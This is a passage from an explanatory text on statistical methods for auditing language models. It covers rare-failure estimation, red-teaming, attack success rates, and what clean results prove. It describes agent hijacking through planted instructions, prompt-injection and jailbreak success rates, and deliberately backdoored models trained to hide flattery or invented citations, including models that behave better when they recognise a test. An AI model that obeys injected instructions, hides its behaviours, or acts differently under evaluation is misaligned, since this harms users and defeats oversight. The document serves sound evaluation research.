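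Large weights caused more trouble when models wrote out full answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted LURE to this setting in two ways, and neither did better than random sampling. The surrogate was often confident about questions on which the tested model was unsure. Those questions were unlikely to be selected, so the few that were selected had very large weights.

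Liu and colleagues replaced the individual weights with five groups of questions, based on how much a smaller model's ten answers to each question differed in meaning. They then drew at random within each group, taking more from groups where they expected results to vary. They needed 15% to 28% fewer labels to reach the same precision as random sampling. The gain is modest partly because, apart from rounding, their formula never sets one group's sampling rate at more than 1.67 times another's, whereas the auditor in the worked example sampled risky prompts at 99 times the rate of the rest. They used only questions with checkable answers, so their results provide little evidence about rare safety failures.

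### Failures too rare to sample

For a failure that occurs once in a million prompts, an auditor can use *importance sampling*. She draws prompts from a new distribution $q$, in which the failure is much more common, and weights each failure by how much more or less likely that prompt is in the original distribution $p$:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}] = E_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on } x]\right].$$

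If the new distribution makes the failing prompts 100,000 times as common, about one draw in ten fails. In 1,000 draws she sees about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/100,000, and correctly estimates a failure rate of one in a million.

But suppose a second kind of failure is just as common in real use, and the new distribution makes it 100 times rarer. She will almost certainly miss it and report half the true rate. If she did draw one, its weight of 100 would push her estimate to about 10%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the new distribution produces plenty of failures.

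Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using cases where they could measure the true probability. They used three very small language models and eight artificial sources of text, such as random English words. A "failure" meant that the model ranked one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and source to find tokens that ranked first with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had only 65,536 runs to estimate those probabilities, so random sampling would almost always have found no failures.

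One version of importance sampling raised the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token favoured the target. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, guided by a technique from a program that searches for jailbreaks. Both were more accurate than random sampling or methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity. The token-by-token version did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, presumably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

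An auditor shouldn't expect the same accuracy as Wu and Hilton. Many of their raw estimates were zero, so they adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens, which a real audit wouldn't have. They also drew every input token independently, unlike the tokens in real users' prompts, and studied only single-token outputs.

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimation method if the auditor can compute $p(x)/q(x)$, the ratio of a prompt's probability in ordinary use to its probability under the red-teaming method. The auditor may be able to compute $q(x)$ for an automated attacker that samples its prompts, but a person who rewords requests by hand can't say how likely she was to write each one. The auditor also needs $p(x)$, which is hard to know for free-form text.

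The ratio is easier to compute for a model's answers, because a language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a fixed prompt, samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, and reweights them to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. Both methods estimate how often the model fails on a given prompt, even when failures are very rare, but the auditor still needs a sampling frame to choose which prompts to test.

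#### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst prompt in a large deployment from a small test. They measure the failure probability $p$ of each test prompt and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme-value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, the score exceeded by one prompt in $n$ follows a straight line:

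$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi + b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line. For example, if one prompt in 100 had a failure probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 had a failure probability above 1%, the line would predict that one in 10,000 has a failure probability above about 5% and one in 100,000 above about 13%.

To test this, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To simplify computation, they defined failure in the main tests as producing one specific harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases,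 compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to a real audit, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. But repeated sampling brings back the winner's curse. If 10,000 prompts all failed 1% of the time and each had 100 runs, the highest measured rate would probably be 6% or 7%. The forecasts and the rates they were checked against both came from this kind of sampling, so both could be inflated without the comparison revealing it. The main tests avoid this problem because the researchers calculated the probabilities directly from the model.

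The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, but real attackers change their prompts when they learn what works. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular service may handle billions of requests a day.

### Reporting the worst of many regions

Weights correct for prompts having unequal chances of being selected, but they don't correct for testing many regions and then highlighting the worst. An auditor who does this needs a stricter standard of evidence.

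The earlier illustration has 50 regions, with 200 prompts in each and a true failure rate of 5% everywhere. A one-sided test at the 5% level flags any region with a measured rate above about 7.5%. Testing all 50 regions this way gives a 90% chance of flagging at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each region is tested at the 0.1% level, which raises the threshold to about 9.8%.

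Both thresholds rely on the normal approximation, which works poorly this far into the tail. At 9.8%, the chance of at least one false alarm is still about 12%. The exact binomial calculation gives a threshold of 22 failures in a region, or 11%. But a region with a true failure rate of 10%, twice the baseline, would reach that threshold only about a third of the time.

#### Bounds that hold for every region at once

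Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate bounds that all hold at once with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. They developed the method to check whether an algorithm treats some groups of people worse than others, but the groups could also be topics or types of prompt.

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit's own results, with replacement.
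2. For every region, calculate how far its rate in the new sample exceeds its original rate, scaled to allow for the region's size.
3. Keep only the largest of these gaps.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that 95% of the largest gaps stay below.
5. Convert that value into a margin for each region, and subtract the margin from the region's measured rate to get a lower bound.

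The margins cover the largest error in any region, so the bounds stay valid even if the auditor looks at all the results and then picks the region she finds most alarming. Bonferroni bounds also have this property, but resampling has the advantage of accounting for overlap between regions. "Women", "people under 25" and "women under 25" share many of the same data points, but the Bonferroni correction treats them as three unrelated tests. For 50 regions that share no prompts, the two approaches should give similar results.

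Cherian and Candès applied their methods to COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Earlier critics had focused on race, but they checked combinations of race, sex and age, and found that nearly every group under 25 had a false-positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average. When flagging groups this way, they limited the share of false discoveries, as Pope and colleagues did in their search for side effects. They reserve the stricter joint guarantee for certifying that an algorithm performs adequately, because wrongly certifying an algorithm does more harm than wrongly flagging a group.

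The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In simulations, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held 81% to 87% of the time with 100 or 200 data points, and 88% to 91% of the time with 1,600. The method also needs some failures, because if an audit found none, every resample would be identical and the margins would be zero.

#### Allowing for the selection itself

Joint bounds are valid however the auditor picks a region. If she picked it by a definite rule, she can instead use *selective inference*, which measures how surprising a result is given that it passed the rule.

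Suppose she publishes only regions with at least 16 failures in 200, the cutoff for a single test at the 5% level. One of them has 18 failures, or 9%. If its true rate is 5%, the chance of 18 or more failures is 1.2%, which looks like good evidence of a problem. But she would never have published a region with fewer than 16, and chance produces 16 or more in 4.4% of regions. The relevant probability is

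$$\Pr[X \ge 18 \mid X \ge 16] = \frac{0.012}{0.044} \approx 27\%.$$

Most of the apparent evidence came from the filter. A region with 22 failures would still be fairly convincing, at about 1%. This approach corrects for the problem Yarkoni described, in which researchers choose their regions beforehand but report only the significant ones.

The calculation depends on the exact selection rule. If the auditor publishes the region with the most failures, she has to condition on its having beaten the other 49. If she lowered the cutoff after seeing results she disliked, the formula for the final cutoff is wrong. Selective inference also gives very wide intervals for results that barely passed the cutoff, since they would look much the same whether the true rate was high or ordinary. If she can run new prompts, she will usually learn more by testing the selected region again.

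### What no formula repairs

Weighting can't account for prompts that had no chance of selection. If the auditor's list omits 1% of real traffic, such as conversations in a language she can't read, her estimate of 0.30% is compatible with a true overall rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.3%. More draws from the same list won't narrow that range. She can assume that the missing prompts resemble the others, but she can't test that assumption with her data.

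A search that nobody recorded is just as hard to correct for. When a team tests 50 regions, 22 failures in 200 count as evidence of a problem. If the team had looked at 5,000 regions before choosing its 50, the same standard would require 26 failures. A team that spent a month trying prompts and discarding the dull ones can't say how many regions it considered, so nobody can calculate the right threshold.

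Sometimes an auditor can estimate weights afterwards. The Stanford chapter suggests training a classifier to tell benchmark prompts from real ones and using its predictions to work out which kinds of prompt are over-represented. This can correct for a benchmark with too many algebra questions, but not for prompts that someone kept because the model failed on them. Those failures depend partly on chance variation in the model's responses, and the classifier's only input is the wording of the prompts.

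Weights also multiply the judge's mistakes. If the one low-risk failure in the worked example was a false alarm, the estimate drops from 0.30% to 0.10%. A judge that wrongly flags one acceptable output in a thousand has a 39% chance of raising at least one false alarm in the 500 low-risk prompts. Someone should therefore read the failures with the largest weights first.

Human labels can correct a biased judge more systematically. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Stanford AIMS Lab also describes, runs the automatic judge on all $N$ outputs and has people label a random sample of $n$. If $\hat y_i$ is the judge's verdict and $y_i$ the human one, the estimate is

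$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} (y_i - \hat y_i).$$

The second term estimates the judge's average error and removes it, if the human labels are right. When the judge's errors are as rare as one in a thousand, a small random sample may not contain any. The auditor can then have people read all the flagged outputs, as in Illustration 3, and a random sample of the rest, weighting each group according to its chance of selection. A failure found among the unflagged outputs would again have a very large weight.

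## When searching for the worst case is the right test, and what finding nothing proves

For some decisions, the failure rate in ordinary use is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose an AI agent that reads a company's email will forward every stored file to a stranger if a message contains certain words. Ordinary correspondents never write those words, so a random sample of traffic would correctly put the failure rate near zero. But an attacker who finds the words once can send them to every company that uses the agent.

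### The case for searching

Attackers study a model before they choose their inputs, so a security tester has to do the same. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this when it tested whether outsiders could hijack AI agents by planting instructions in the data the agents read. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* covers an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed new attacks for this model on a random subset of tasks and tried them on held-out tasks, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. Reporting the best of several attacks inflates the success rate a little, but that can hardly explain a 70-point difference.

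The search did not use the final tasks, so the 81% is a fair estimate of how well that attack works on tasks of this kind, but it does not measure how often anyone will try it.

Random testing can also miss failures when there is no attacker. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand but still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random tester would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, more than the 300,000 it was trained on. The researchers instead trained a predictor on data from earlier stages of training, when the humanoid fell more often. They drew many starting positions at random, ran the one the predictor rated riskiest, and repeated this until the humanoid fell, which typically took 33 episodes. In simulated driving, the same method typically found a crash in 5 episodes,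 compared with 1,000 for random testing.

The predictor helps only if the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. Replaying the starting positions that had made the humanoid fall during training typically took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, so it was a much weaker search method than modeling what those falls had in common.

One failure can also settle whether a model can produce a certain harmful output, which no number of clean outputs can do. Kaur compares the hypothesis that it can with the hypothesis that it can't. If the auditor's checks would let a false finding through only 1% of the time, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by up to 100. Clean outputs hardly change those odds when the failure is rare, because the auditor would probably have missed it anyway. If the output is dangerous enough, a developer doesn't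 need to know its frequency before delaying a release.

### What a search can claim

A search can prove that a failure exists and show how often attackers succeed within a stated limit, such as 15 attempts per task. It can't show how common the failure is in ordinary use.

Testing only whether any attack can succeed has become a poor way to tell models apart. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Participants succeeded at least once against every model, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models.

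The number of attempts matters because a determined attacker can try again. When CAISI repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had the same 57% chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some must rarely work.

An auditor can't convert a single-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate without knowing how the risk is spread. Suppose models A and B each comply with harmful requests 2% of the time. A has a 2% chance of complying with any request, while B always complies with 2% of requests and never with the others. Over 50 attempts, A will comply at least once with

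$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 64\%$$

of the requests, and B still with only 2%.

Real models fall between these extremes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes prompt injection success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, the second figure would be about 3%. In the same test, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% within 15 attempts. Because both models were tested with the same number of attempts, comparing these rates is more useful than comparing the models' most alarming transcripts.

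### Reporting a search fairly

A reader can't interpret ten successful attacks without knowing whether they took 50 attempts or 50,000. The team should therefore report how many attempts it made, including those it abandoned because they weren't working, and define what counts as an attempt. The definition matters because one prompt can produce several responses. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, so the card doesn't show what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

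The report should also give the stopping rule. Suppose many teams each stop at their first success, and every attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding. If each team reports one success divided by its number of attempts, the reported rates will average about 4.7%, because teams that stop early report very high rates. Fixing the number of attempts beforehand avoids this bias. In a real search, the chance of success changes as the team learns, so even an unbiased average describes that search and not any single prompt.

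The team should rerun each successful prompt a fixed number of times and report how often it succeeds, excluding the run that first revealed it. A prompt that succeeds in 3 of 100 reruns and one that succeeds in 97 both prove that the failure exists, but the second poses a much greater risk when an attacker has only one chance.

When the team compares models, it should give searchers the same number of attempts and the same time, skill and access for each model, and let them adapt their attacks to each one. Reusing attacks found on one model to test another brings back the bias of testing a new model on an old one's failures. CAISI found that attacks that worked on the more robust models in the competition were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around.

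### When attack success rates are comparable

Researchers often publish an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack got the model to comply. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two such rates support a conclusion about safety only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and the test measures those quantities accurately. They liken violating the first condition to comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

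One of its examples is a published comparison in which a new attack method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method produced 392 responses to each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The established method produced only one response per request. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap between the scores doesn't show that the new method was better.

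Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition alone could achieve. They gave a small Llama 2 model 160 unmodified requests from another study, 50 times each under one sampling setting, and it complied at least once with 83% of them. In the original study, the best of 17 attack methods had scored 88% on this model with a similar number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who claims to have a powerful attack should first show that it works better than repeating the unmodified request.

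To make the quantities comparable, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend writing down a *threat model* that specifies what counts as success, the distribution of harmful goals, and the attacker's resources. The prompts and the judge have to match the threat model, but often they don't. The study with the 160 requests included ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues considered complying with only one of them a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, with seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

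A judge can also favour one of two models while being equally accurate on both. In the paper's example, two models each comply with half of the requests, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. But it makes more false alarms on one model and misses more compliant outputs from the other, so the measured compliance rates are 60% and 46%. Earlier researchers found a real case in which two judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for compliance but rarely did so with other models. The judge's rates of false alarms and misses therefore need to be checked separately for each model.

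Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming to look for examples can provide an "existence proof" and uncover problems nobody expected. They object when someone turns the results into a percentage and ranks models by it.

### How instructions shape what red-teamers find

Two teams with equal budgets can find different things because their instructions differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists instructions, team make-up and the number of attack rounds among the choices that can significantly change a red team's results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured the effect of instructions while holding the attacker and its method fixed.

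The study used five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An automated attacker then used each version to produce 100 attacks on each of five open models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

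| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower category | 16.1% |
| Names a specific harm within the category | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With / without examples | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without definitions of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

In their statistical model, the kind of harm affected the odds of success nearly as much as the target model did. Switching to another kind of harm typically changed the odds by a factor of 1.24, and switching to another target model by 1.31.

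The figures for examples and definitions are the least reliable. Each original set of instructions either had examples or didn't, so even with thousands of attacks per text, the comparison is between two groups drawn from five texts that also differ in other ways. The success rate also ignores severity, and attackers given broad instructions may have pursued milder harms. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% when the instructions named a specific severe harm. The researchers found the same overall patterns with a proprietary frontier model as the attacker, but they have not yet tested human red-teamers.

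Feffer and colleagues conclude that red teams should disclose their instructions, or at least describe them if publishing the exact text would help attackers. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a team found few psychological harms because the model is safe or because nobody asked the team to look for them.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor runs 520 independent prompts, the size of the AdvBench collection, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a result is $(1-p)^{520}$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound of

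$$1 - 0.05^{1/520} \approx 0.57\%,$$

or about one in 174. This figure appears in Kaur, whose preprint is the fullest treatment of clean red-team results. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security firm, and security firms may benefit from the preprint's argument that skilled searching can be worth more than a large benchmark. The main formulas are simple enough for anyone to check, and they are correct.

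The bound covers only the population that the auditor sampled. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that one kind of attack never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. A clean result from the coding environment is not evidence about the interface, just as a clean run on AdvBench is not evidence about ordinary conversations.

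Related prompts also weaken the bound. If the 520 prompts come in 52 families of ten, a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a family raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 0.8% under the beta-binomial, a standard model for clustered data. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 2%. If all ten members of a family always pass or fail together, the auditor has effectively run 52 tests, and the bound is 5.6%.

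#### Could the search have told the difference?

An upper bound works for a random sample, but a search has no population to which the bound could apply. Kaur therefore asks how much more likely a clean result would be if the model were safe than if it were unsafe. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one trial finds a failure in an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the chance that it finds one in an acceptably safe model. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the *likelihood ratio* is

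$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

The auditor multiplies her earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth. The table uses Kaur's invented rates, and its last column shows how each ratio changes the odds.

| Test with no failures found | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Trials | Odds shift towards "safe" by a factor of |
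|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 prompts | 1.3 |
| Search that separates the models well | 90% | 10% | 1 campaign | 9 |
| Search that separates them poorly | 90% | 85% | 1 campaign | 1.5 |
| Search that doesn't separate them | 90% | 90% | any number | 1 |

The last search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but it succeeds just as often against safe ones, so a failed search gives the auditor no evidence about whether the model is safe. An attack success rate gives her $q_1$ at best, and she also needs $q_0$.

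Kaur claims in a caption that campaigns with the same $q_1$ differ a hundredfold in the evidence they provide, but the table beneath it shows about a fivefold difference per campaign, measured on a logarithmic scale. Kaur also claims in the abstract that a clean result can outweigh a single failure. The calculation is right for 520 prompts and a choice between true failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, but both results favour the lower rate. The auditor would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower one, so even a single failure shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 7, compared with 14 for a clean result.

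The formula also shows that random prompts become impractical when even rare failures make a model unsafe. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To justify release, a clean result must cut the odds that the model is unsafe to 1 to 100. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, 915 clean prompts are enough. If "unsafe" means one failure in 10,000, and "safe" is again half that, the regulator needs about 92,000. The need for so many prompts is the strongest statistical argument for a search, provided that someone has measured how well the search separates safe models from unsafe ones.

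#### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

An expert who tries 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run only one trial. The prompts all come from the same hunches and blind spots, so if her first idea was hopeless, the next 99 attempts may be too. Counting them as 100 independent trials would make one failed campaign look like overwhelming evidence of safety. A second trial requires another person to start from the beginning without seeing her notes. For an automated attacker, Kaur accepts a restart with a new random seed and no shared memory as a second trial, but two runs of the same attacker may still miss the same things.

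#### Models that are known to be unsafe

To estimate $q_1$, the auditor has to run her search on a model she knows has the problem, much as a laboratory checks a medical test on a sample from an infected patient. Without this check, a clean result could mean that the model is safe or that the search can't detect the problem.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such reference models by training Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and then training the models not to disclose them. An automated investigator questioned each model and made at most ten guesses about what was wrong. Its guesses included a correct one in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

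Suppose, for illustration, that the investigator would also report a problem in 5% of safe models. A run that finds nothing would then multiply the odds that a model is safe by about 1.5 with ordinary chat and 2.3 with the best tool. Both are weak evidence of safety. Repeating the run would add less evidence than the formula implies, because some behaviours are harder for the investigator to find than others. In 64 runs with ordinary chat, it found a hidden concern for animal welfare 60 times, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users only 17 times.

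How sensitive the search appears also depends on the reference model. The best tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the models that were easiest to audit, while the average across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of model most resembles a future one with a problem nobody planted, so they recommend testing on many kinds. If the real model behaves better when it recognises a test, even a well-chosen reference will make the search look more sensitive than it is.

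Reference models need checking as well. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B against two requirements registered in advance. Each model had to show its supposed behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and do so far more often than an untouched copy of Qwen. Only seven passed. An auditor who found nothing in the other six might have blamed her search when there was little to find. But keeping only the models with obvious behaviour makes the test easier, and a search that passes it may still miss a subtler problem.
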